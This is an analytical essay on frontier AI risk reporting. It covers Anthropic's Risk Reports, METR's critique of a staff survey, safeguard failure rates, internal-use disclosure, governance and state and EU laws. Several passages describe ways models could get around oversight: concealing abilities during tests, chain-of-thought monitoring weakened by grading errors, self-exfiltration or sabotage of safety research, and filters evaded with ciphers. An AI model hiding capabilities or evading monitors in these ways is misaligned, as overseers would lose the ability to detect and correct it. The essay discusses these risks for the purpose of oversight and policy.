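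IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was just under 41. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta all scored in the middle, which led the researchers to suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies usually disclosed that they had evaluated their models for capabilities and risks, but often gave too little information about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers could not rule out that a model had memorised the answers.

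The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but this probably overstates how much more secretive companies became. The researchers changed many of the indicators. Also, every company in the 2024 index had submitted a report, often with information it had never published before, and companies that submit reports tend to score higher. The researchers settled the latest scores by October 2025, months before Anthropic published its first Risk Report. Many of the indicators cover topics such as data sources and energy use, so a company could publish an excellent risk assessment and still get a mediocre score.

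### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows how a few missing facts can hide a weak argument. The argument behind its "very low" rating for automated R&D had three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It was therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so the model was not close to automating those either.

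The first step relied mainly on the staff survey. Anthropic had automated tests of these skills, but most had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to rule anything out. Anthropic summed up the survey in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

METR obtained the survey questions and asked what had happened. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which it published in May 2026, contains enough detail to write a fuller summary:

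> Sixteen staff answered our survey, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. Eleven chose the lowest available answer, "under 50%". We contacted the other five. Four then agreed with that answer, and the fifth never answered the question directly. We told staff in the survey's title and introduction that we would use the results to decide whether the model had reached our next safety level.

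This version contains nothing that would help an attacker or a competitor, and it makes the result look much weaker. Someone who saw a 45% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have given the same answer as someone who saw a 0.1% chance. Fifteen answers of "under 50%" could therefore reflect a risk that nobody would call very low. METR regarded this as a significant problem and suggested adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

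The follow-up conversations are also a concern, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. It had disclosed in the system card for Opus 4.6 that five people first gave a higher answer. It explained that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. This may well be true, and METR, which saw summaries of the conversations, found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But any mistakes the company corrected were likely to be in one direction, and nobody would have found out if some of the other eleven had misread the question too.

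In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". It also noticed that the Risk Report left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements staff were asked to imagine. The omission made the result sound stronger, because a model that fails with modest improvements might still succeed with large ones.

The small sample was a lesser problem for METR, but it still matters. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers believed the model could do the job, a random group of sixteen would include none of them nearly one time in five. The report should also have included how long the respondents had used the model. METR's own trials of AI's effect on programmers had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately, especially for a model they have barely tried.

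The argument had other problems that better reporting of the survey would not have fixed. Anthropic did not explicitly argue for treating AI research as an early indicator for other fields, although METR thought it probably was one. Anthropic also considered only full automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the direction of the research, that would not count as full automation. But it could still speed up AI progress enormously, which is the danger Anthropic was trying to rule out.

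METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported that conclusion, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes, an analysis of how staff used it and its results on an index of general capability, all of which made METR less worried. Some of the evidence missing from the public report would have strengthened Anthropic's case. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

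METR published a second version of its review, which assumes that Anthropic will correct the description of the survey. In it, METR rates the information as sufficient but still finds significant problems with the reasoning. An accurate description lets readers see that the evidence is weak, but the company then has to find better evidence, a limit that McCaslin and colleagues acknowledged in STREAM. METR suggested a larger survey with neutral wording and measures that might give earlier warning, such as how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient.

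### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on 14 August, runs to 186 pages and covers its models as of 15 July. It deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated R&D, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part has the most formal argument. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model is doing something a fully informed and reasonable person would object to, even if its output looks harmless. Anthropic divides the danger into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. It then breaks each of these down in the same way:

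risk = probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The total risk is the sum of the three results. Eight numbered claims support the estimate. For instance, Anthropic claims that it is very unlikely to have missed pervasive misalignment, and that if it had, it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Readers can't multiply the terms because they are phrases, not numbers. But they can see which claim they disagree with and what depends on it, which was much harder in February.

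In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) used the report this way, accepting some claims and rejecting others. One claim is that eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company, cover the danger. Mowshowitz found the list useful but did not believe that ruling out those eight routes rules out the rest. He also doubted that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model. Anthropic had found the three intrusions it disclosed in July only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old test runs.

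Much of Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that its models are bad at hiding what they do, and the company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The evidence for this claim comes from tests in which models struggled to conceal their actions or to reason without writing their reasoning down. Mowshowitz points out that a model good at hiding things might hide that ability during a test.

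The report also discloses a problem that weakens this evidence. Anthropic watches for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This works best if training never rewards or punishes the reasoning itself, because a model might otherwise learn to write whatever looks good to its overseers. Anthropic found that errors had exposed the reasoning to the grading process in 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Claude Mythos 5. It had previously believed that it had fixed almost all such errors, but then found more. Outsiders could not have discovered this from test scores, and it affects how much anyone should trust those scores.

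According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the report's four risk ratings went up, counting known and novel weapons separately. The rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low", as did the rating for known chemical and biological weapons after Anthropic discovered a gap in its filters. Automated R&D stayed at "low", though Anthropic was less confident than before, and the rating for novel weapons did not change.

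Anthropic thought its arguments on misalignment probably still supported "very low". It later explained that it chose the higher rating because incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. This was a sensible use of contrary evidence, since the incidents suggested that the company might be missing other things too. However, Mowshowitz noticed that one of the eight claims is that the risk from deliberately sabotaged models is "low". If the total includes that risk, it could not have been "very low" even without the incidents.

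These labels are too vague to show how much has changed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released in April with Claude Mythos Preview, called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers cannot tell whether the risk rose more between February and April, when the label stayed the same, or between April and August, when it changed. Mowshowitz could not find a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium". According to METR's review of the February report, Anthropic also applied both labels to automated R&D. It considered the risk from this threat "low for the time being" and the risk of an actual catastrophe "very low".

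Anthropic did give numbers for novel weapons. It put the chance that a given group attempts to develop a weapon much worse than COVID-19 at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the highest figures gives 1 in 500 for each group, and multiplying the lowest gives 1 in 200,000. The overall estimates run from 1 in 50 to 1 in 20,000 per decade. These are ten times higher at both ends, which would be consistent with about ten such groups. Mowshowitz asked how many groups there are and thought several of the figures were much too low, particularly the chance of an accident, given the history of laboratory leaks. He could make these objections only because Anthropic had published the figures. Publishing the range also showed that its top is 400 times its bottom,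 which a one-word rating would not have shown.

The evidence on automated R&D is broader than it was in February. Anthropic now has a test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and a stronger internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%, so readers can see how large the gap is and check it again in the next report.

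They should be careful with the comparison between models, though. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, which lowers that model's score and may exaggerate Model 2's lead over it. This removal doesn't explain Model 2's lead over Mythos 5. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of normal progress. He suspects that the index understates Model 2's capability because Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not give it a full set of general skills. Model 2 would look like a small step if a company published only the index, and a large one if it published only CoBench.

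Anthropic also addressed the possibility that AI could speed up research without fully automating it, which METR had found missing in February. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code in the company's products, and that Anthropic considers its research significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast. The company also looked at fields outside AI, including biotechnology, energy, semiconductors and weapons development. This begins to answer METR's objection that Anthropic had never justified using AI research as an early indicator for everything else, but some of the evidence is very thin. The estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from an interview with one person.

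## What to report about safeguards, internal use and responsible people

A risk rating depends on safeguards as well as capability tests, so a report has to describe both with the same care. A table listing every place where people could use the models and the filters running in each might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters, because someone would have had to enter which filters applied to contractors.

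### What a safeguard covers and how often it fails

Companies can easily overstate a safeguard's coverage. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has experts grade nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In its survey response for the index, OpenAI said that an AI monitor reads the full record, including the chain of thought, of "all standard internal coding agent deployments". This coverage is broad, but readers would also need to know which deployments are not standard.

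Reporting what a safeguard excludes is just as important. Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more capable models in May 2025, according to its public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Someone who knew only that the company met the standard would have overestimated its protection against a dishonest engineer.

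Readers also need to know who attacked the safeguard, for how long and with how much inside knowledge. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Jacob Charnock and three colleagues, gives two examples. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. UK and US government testers, working with non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters, found that users could evade them with ciphers and other tricks. Testers with only the public product might have found none of these weaknesses, so a report that testers failed to break a safeguard means little unless it also describes the testers.

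The most useful figure to report about safeguards is their failure rate, but companies can often leave it out. Anthropic promises only to discuss how effective its safeguards are. Companies that follow the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code of Practice on the most severe risks, must describe their safeguards' limitations in the Model Report. Neither Anthropic's commitment nor the chapter expressly requires a failure rate.

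The risk implied by a safeguard's failure rate also depends on how many times an attacker can try. Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. If the company closes the account after three attempts, the chance is about 3% per account. The company should therefore report what stops people from trying again.

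The number of tests matters too. In the invented example of Case 14, the repaired filter failed in 2 of 200 attempts, or 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%. An attacker who made 100 attempts would then have a chance of roughly 10% to 97% of succeeding at least once.

Most companies use several safeguards together. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers: access controls, filters that work in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for finding and fixing new jailbreaks. Companies should measure the layers together instead of multiplying their separate miss rates, because the same attack may get past more than one layer. If a filter and a monitor each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 1% get past both. If the ciphers that get past the filter also get past the monitor, the combined rate could be close to 10%. Companies should also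 report how many harmless requests their safeguards block, since a filter can catch more attacks just by blocking more requests.

The report should explain who can switch a safeguard off, since a single setting was enough to disable Anthropic's filters for contractors. Readers would want to know how many people can change such a setting, whether one person can do it alone, and whether anyone else receives an alert. For AI that could automate research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry limit the ability of all employees, including the chief executive, to get around company rules on internal use.

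### Giving the result without the method

Knowing that a filter fails 1% of the time helps an attacker very little. The prompts that got through would help much more, and so would a copy of the filter, because the attacker could practise on it without risking a banned account. Anthropic's policy and the EU Code both let companies remove such details from the public versions of their reports.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch particular violations. A company can usually publish the principles it trains a model to follow without revealing a specific weakness. The design of an internal monitor is more sensitive because people, or a misaligned model, could use it to avoid detection. Kolt and colleagues hesitated over sharing alignment techniques because of competition, which this distinction does not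 address.

Anthropic's 2024 list of planned security controls has a sensible level of detail. Anthropic disclosed, for example, that it would plant decoys, including fake model weights, to detect intruders. This doesn't help a thief much, and may even make the thief doubt that a stolen file is real, but revealing where the decoys are would make them useless.

A company can say which attackers its security against theft is designed to stop, even if it cannot easily express that security as a failure rate. The EU Code requires companies to set such a goal, which must include outside attackers who do not work for a state. The European Commission defines these as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with no existing access to the company. A company could publish its goal and say whether similarly capable outside testers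 had broken in. The public would learn much more from this than from a promise of "industry-leading security", without the company revealing any of its controls.

A company can solve part of the problem by repairing a weakness before it publishes the result. When a weakness has no quick repair, the company should give the details to the government and raise the public risk rating immediately, even if it cannot yet fully explain why.

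### Models at work inside the company

Developers use their most capable models to write code, generate training data and test other models, sometimes long before the public can use them. A misaligned or compromised model used this way could distort safety research, put vulnerabilities into the company's software or corrupt the training of its successor. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies report on any model used for such work, whether or not it is on sale. They sort the information to be reported into four categories.

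| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Benefit | Risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research skill; share of internal computing they use | Outsiders can follow how quickly AI research is becoming automated | Rivals may learn of a new model early and speed up their own work | Tell auditors and regulators first and publish after a short delay; give approximate figures |
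| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human direction; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how much damage a failure could do | Rivals may copy working methods; critics may object to the lack of oversight | Publish a summary and give details to trusted third parties |
| Safeguards | Monitoring in place; whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors; scores on misalignment tests | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers can find them too | Publish an overview and send the details through secure channels |
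| Governance | Forbidden uses; approximate number and seniority of staff with access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Outsiders can see how few people control a powerful system | Bad findings embarrass the company, so it may stop looking for them | Publish a summary and let reviewers keep their findings confidential |

Companies have already published some details of their internal use. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed that its researchers used the coding model Codex to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. Anthropic disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before using it widely internally, and that staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from the model.

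The date when broad internal use of a model began is also worth disclosing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished their safety tests only after a period of broad internal use. A system card could truthfully say that outside experts had tested the model before release without readers realising that employees had already been using it in their work. The date would show them this, and is unlikely to reveal a trade secret once the model is public.

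Capability scores may be less informative than Charnock and colleagues hope. They suggest two public tests, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but acknowledge that the best models may soon score too high for the results to be informative. A general test may also understate the abilities of a model built for internal work, as with Anthropic's Model 2. A company should include at least one test based on its own research work, even if it has to keep the questions private.

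Human review is also easy to overstate. A developer could report that an expert reviews 100% of changes to the training process, even if that expert approves hundreds of changes a day. Charnock and colleagues therefore also ask how the review works. A count of the errors caught in review would be better still, but they think a regulator might have to receive it privately because it could reveal gaps in oversight.

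Charnock and colleagues would give sensitive figures only to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements, because rivals who learn that a company has suddenly moved much of its computing power to internal research might do the same. But the public would then miss one of the clearest signs that AI research is speeding up. Publishing a rounded figure a few months late would be a reasonable compromise.

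They have no complete remedy for embarrassment, and acknowledge that a regulator may dislike what it reads. That possibility is a poor reason to withhold anything, because companies inform regulators partly so that they can object. They also worry that companies will excuse weak governance by pointing to competitors whose governance is worse.

Charnock and colleagues say companies unwilling to disclose everything should prioritise four items: the behaviours they watch for and how they would respond, how their internal models differ from their public ones, which safeguards apply to the internal models, and how much of the training process human experts review. They expect the extra work to be modest after the first report, partly because companies could publish redacted versions of the quarterly summaries they must already file under state law.

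They also argue that companies have little incentive to mislead, since written statements can later be used against them. That risk probably deters false statements more than incomplete ones, such as Anthropic's one-sentence summary of its staff survey.

### Who writes, who approves and who can say no

Outsiders also need to know who wrote the assessment, who approved it, who could have stopped the release and whom to contact about a problem. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether the people judging the risk were independent of the people selling the product.

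Anthropic describes its process in unusual detail. Its own experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the reviewers' comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve the report and decide what to do about the models it covers. Afterwards, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision, the report and the internal comments. They have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

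This leaves some doubt about who can say no. The policy does not explain what happens if the chief executive and the Officer disagree. In ordinary cases, the board and the Trust learn of a decision only after the two executives have made it.

The Officer also has several jobs that could conflict: approving development and release decisions, interpreting the policy and receiving complaints that the company has broken it. Anthropic therefore gives staff at least one other executive to complain to, who must not report to the Officer, and involves a board member if the complaint is about the Officer. The policy makes no similar provision for complaints about the chief executive, although the board gets a quarterly update on all complaints.

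At other companies, it is often less clear who can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives, and found that xAI had not defined who makes such decisions.

The EU Code separates four responsibilities. The European Commission presumes that a company has allocated them properly if it follows this arrangement:

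- Oversight belongs to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another independent body.
- Ownership belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- Support and monitoring belong to another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- Assurance, meaning checks on whether the whole process works, belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit.

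Companies must describe this allocation in their safety frameworks and explain in each Model Report how they decided to proceed. Separating ownership from monitoring is the most valuable part, because an executive who has promised a product by June is badly placed to judge whether to delay it. However, none of the four responsibilities expressly includes the power to stop a release.

California's SB 53 focuses more on procedure. As quoted by Charnock and colleagues, it requires large developers to publish how they review their assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also explain how they manage the risk of an internal model getting around its oversight. A company could probably satisfy both requirements by describing a review committee without saying who sits on it or who can overrule it. METR's *Example Safety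 and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws on the Code and SB 53, has sections on responsibilities and internal-use reports, so a company could cover both topics in one document.

### When a name is necessary

Outsiders sometimes need to know who holds a role, as well as its title, to ask whether that person's other duties are compatible with it. GovAI notes that Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version of its policy. According to AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the role in 2024. A chief science officer presumably has some responsibility for research, and the EU Code's model arrangement would not let someone with that responsibility also be the executive who monitors risk. Anthropic may have given the monitoring duty to somebody else, and the Code allows other arrangements.

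Naming people also carries risks. Someone who approves an unpopular release, or delays a popular one, may face harassment, and a name is almost impossible to withdraw once it is online. Spies could use a list of the employees who can reach the model weights or disable a filter to choose whom to bribe, threaten or deceive. A company should therefore publish only the approximate number and seniority of people with access to internal models, as Charnock and colleagues suggest. Anthropic's policy also allows redactions to protect individuals' privacy.

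These costs are lowest for the people whose names matter most. A chief executive is already famous, so a signature on a risk report adds very little danger and makes it harder to blame a failure on an anonymous committee. A biologist who helped write the report may be much easier to intimidate, and readers would learn more from that person's qualifications than from the name. A sensible division would look like this:

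| Person | What the public should see | What the regulator should see |
|---|---|---|
| Writers of the assessment | Team, expertise, reporting line and number who disagreed with the conclusion | Name of the lead writer |
| Person who approves it | Name and position | Name, position and dated signature |
| Person or body that can stop a release | Name and position, and who can overrule them | The same, with a deputy and an emergency number |
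| Contact for the regulator | That one exists | Name, deputy and direct number |
| Contact for people reporting problems | A working address, who reads it, and an alternative if the complaint is about that person | The same |
| Staff who can disable a safeguard | Approximate number | Positions, with names available on inspection |

Publishing job titles instead of names doesn't always protect people. If a company has only one head of biosecurity testing, anyone can identify them in a few minutes, so for a small team it is safer to publish only the department. Writers who want public credit should be free to take it.

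The contact for reporting problems should be a position rather than a named person, because individuals go on holiday and change jobs. The EU Code requires companies to tell users and other businesses about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. Employees need more protection because they may be accusing their own managers. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers covered by SB 53 must give employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what the company has done about their reports.

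### How nine companies compare

The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index is the broadest recent comparison of these arrangements. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent it to seven outside experts, who graded the companies in six areas. One area, governance and accountability, covers a company's legal structure, how open and how good its whistleblowing policy is, and how it has treated people who spoke up. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

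Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as whether employees can report anonymously and whether the policy forbids retaliation. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. No other company averaged above 1.

A good policy can still be hard to find. Google scored almost as high as Anthropic because it had described its policy in the survey, but it got only 2 out of 10 for making the policy easy to find. The leading companies also had different weaknesses. OpenAI got full marks and Anthropic got zero for both acknowledging reports within a week and giving feedback within three months. Their scores were reversed for protecting employees who take concerns about AI risk to outside safety bodies.

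A written policy may not match what happens to people who use it. The reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies. They were especially critical of Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising the company.

The scores measure disclosure as well as conduct, because a company gets zero on any point for which the Institute found no information. DeepSeek's zero therefore does not prove that its employees have no protection. Only five companies answered the survey, and the Institute could not verify their answers. The experts could weigh the evidence in each area as they liked, so a small difference between two grades means little. The overall grades, which are separate from the governance grades, partly reflect whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.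 Endorsing the call is a policy position and does not show how openly the company reports its risks.

No company scored any points for publishing data on how well its whistleblowing system works, such as how many reports it receives, how quickly it investigates them and how often people complain of retaliation. These figures would not help an attacker or a competitor, and Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish whistleblowing statistics every year.

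## Regular reports: what laws and company policies require

Until recently, companies decided for themselves whether to publish any of this information, but laws now require them to publish some of it regularly. The EU's AI Act and *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, are already in force. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which both copy much of SB 53, take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because the leading developers will operate in all three states.

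| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
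| What the public receives | Safety framework; report at each release | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| What the government receives | Summary of risk from internal use, sent to the Office of Emergency Services | Same summary, sent to an office in the Department of Financial Services; statement of owners and contacts | Same summary and statement, sent to the state's emergency management agency; redacted audit report | Full framework and Model Report, sent to the AI Office |
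| How often | Internal-use summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule; yearly framework review | Same, but the office must agree to a different schedule; statement every two years | Same as New York, but with a yearly statement and audit | Model Report by the time of release, then at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

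All three states also require prompt reports of serious incidents.

### Who has to report

The states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company that trains or starts training one is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

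This leaves out some companies that could be dangerous. Suppose a start-up raises several billion dollars, trains an enormous model and has almost no sales. When it releases the model, it has to publish only seven facts, none of them about risk: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. If it uses the model only for its own research, it does not have to publish even those. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the main penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers.

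New York originally defined a large developer by computing power, which could have covered this start-up. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the legislature amended the law to use revenue instead. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026.

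### How SB 53 works

SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. The bioweapon threat in Anthropic's reports clearly fits this definition. Two thousand separate frauds of $1 million each probably would not, because no single incident would be large enough, even though the total damage would be $2 billion.

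A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risk from its own use of its models. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

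The law requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but it does not set the thresholds or the safeguards. So a company that rarely used outside assessors could arguably comply by explaining that. New York requires slightly more, since companies there must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

The company then has to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and anything else it did to follow its framework. All of this can go in a system card. SB 53 has no equivalent of the STREAM criteria, so a summary as brief as Anthropic's single sentence on its staff survey could probably satisfy the requirement, provided it was not misleading. Companies also have some control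 over when a report is due, because each explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

These reports do not cover models that the company does not release, such as Anthropic's Model 2. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could therefore use a model for its own research for a year, and have outsiders test it, without having to publish a report.

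SB 53 partly fills this gap with a confidential report. Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The company can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the Office in writing. In New York, the state office must agree to the change, and Illinois also provides for its agency's agreement. Agency agreement is a useful safeguard because a company that wanted less attention could otherwise propose one report a year and argue that this was reasonable.

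The duty applies to assessments the company has made, and SB 53 does not expressly require a new one every quarter. How much the Office learns therefore depends on when the company's framework requires assessments. If the framework requires one whenever staff begin using a more capable model, the Office should hear about each one. If it requires only a yearly review, three of the year's four summaries could contain almost nothing new.

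The Office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the public cannot obtain the internal-use summaries through a records request. From 2027 the Office will publish a yearly report on serious incidents that combines the details and leaves out companies' names, but it does not have to include anything from the summaries. The law expressly allows the Office to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but does not mention passing on the summaries. New York's law does cover sharing summaries, so an official there who read something alarming about biological weapons would have clearer authority to send it to a specialist agency.

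### What New York and Illinois add

New York requires each large developer to file a statement naming its owners and three contacts for government inquiries. A private company must list everyone who holds a stake of at least 5% or held one in the previous five years. The state publishes a list of the companies but leaves out the contacts' details. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a large developer could easily afford.

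New York's office can also write rules, and may consider requiring further reports or publications. This power could become the most important difference between the state laws. For example, New York might be able to require companies by regulation to disclose how often their filters fail, while California would generally need new legislation.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of developers' compliance, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The framework and audit requirements begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in companies' release reports to be machine-readable. This should make it much easier for researchers to compare companies, although it won't make vague summaries more informative.

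### Why the EU's Model Report is different

In the EU, the government receives much more information than the public. A company that follows the Code of Practice gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must cover the limits of the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead with the release. As GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes, it must also specify how the company intends the model to behave. Officials can compare this specification with the test results. If the specification forbids the model from deceiving its operators but the model did so in a test, officials can ask the company to explain the discrepancy.

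The Code of Practice's section on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), asks companies to publish a summary of the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. By contrast, California's SB 53 requires a public report on a released model but no additional confidential one, so state officials may know no more about the model than the public does. They regularly receive private information only about models in internal use, and only in summary.

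Outside experts cannot challenge the EU's Model Reports because the reports are confidential, and California's officials do not receive the evidence they would need to check a public summary. Combining California's public release report with the EU's detailed filing would solve both problems. It would add relatively little work for companies because they could write the public report from the confidential one.

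The EU's timetable is also based on releases. A company must send an updated Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, unless, for example, nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is about to replace the old one. A model that has never been on the market does not trigger this requirement.

Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, a developer keeps documentation on its model up to date and gives the relevant parts to companies that want to build the model into their own products. The developer also gives this documentation to the AI Office on request.

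Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act applies either way. A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering its recall.

### Anthropic's schedule

Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released anything. Each report describes its models and safeguards as of a "coverage date", which can be no more than 30 days before publication. The August 2026 report came out exactly 30 days after its coverage date. Without this limit, a company could publish a report in August that described its models and safeguards in March.

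The report must cover every publicly available model. It must also cover an internal model if Anthropic has determined that its risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those of the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy. The public therefore learns about some unreleased models, but only those that Anthropic judges could be significantly more dangerous.

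It can also take months for a new model to appear in a public report. If staff began using a model on 16 July, the day after the August report's coverage date, Anthropic could leave it out until the next report, due by mid-February 2027, about seven months later. The company must publish an unscheduled update sooner if it judges the model dangerous enough. If SB 53 applies to the model, California should receive a summary of any relevant assessment within about three months. That summary is more recent but less detailed than the public report, so both are useful.

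Frequent reporting deadlines can lead to rushed testing. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and said the delay had allowed better testing. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A sensible schedule could require short updates on internal use every quarter and new versions of the slowest tests twice a year.

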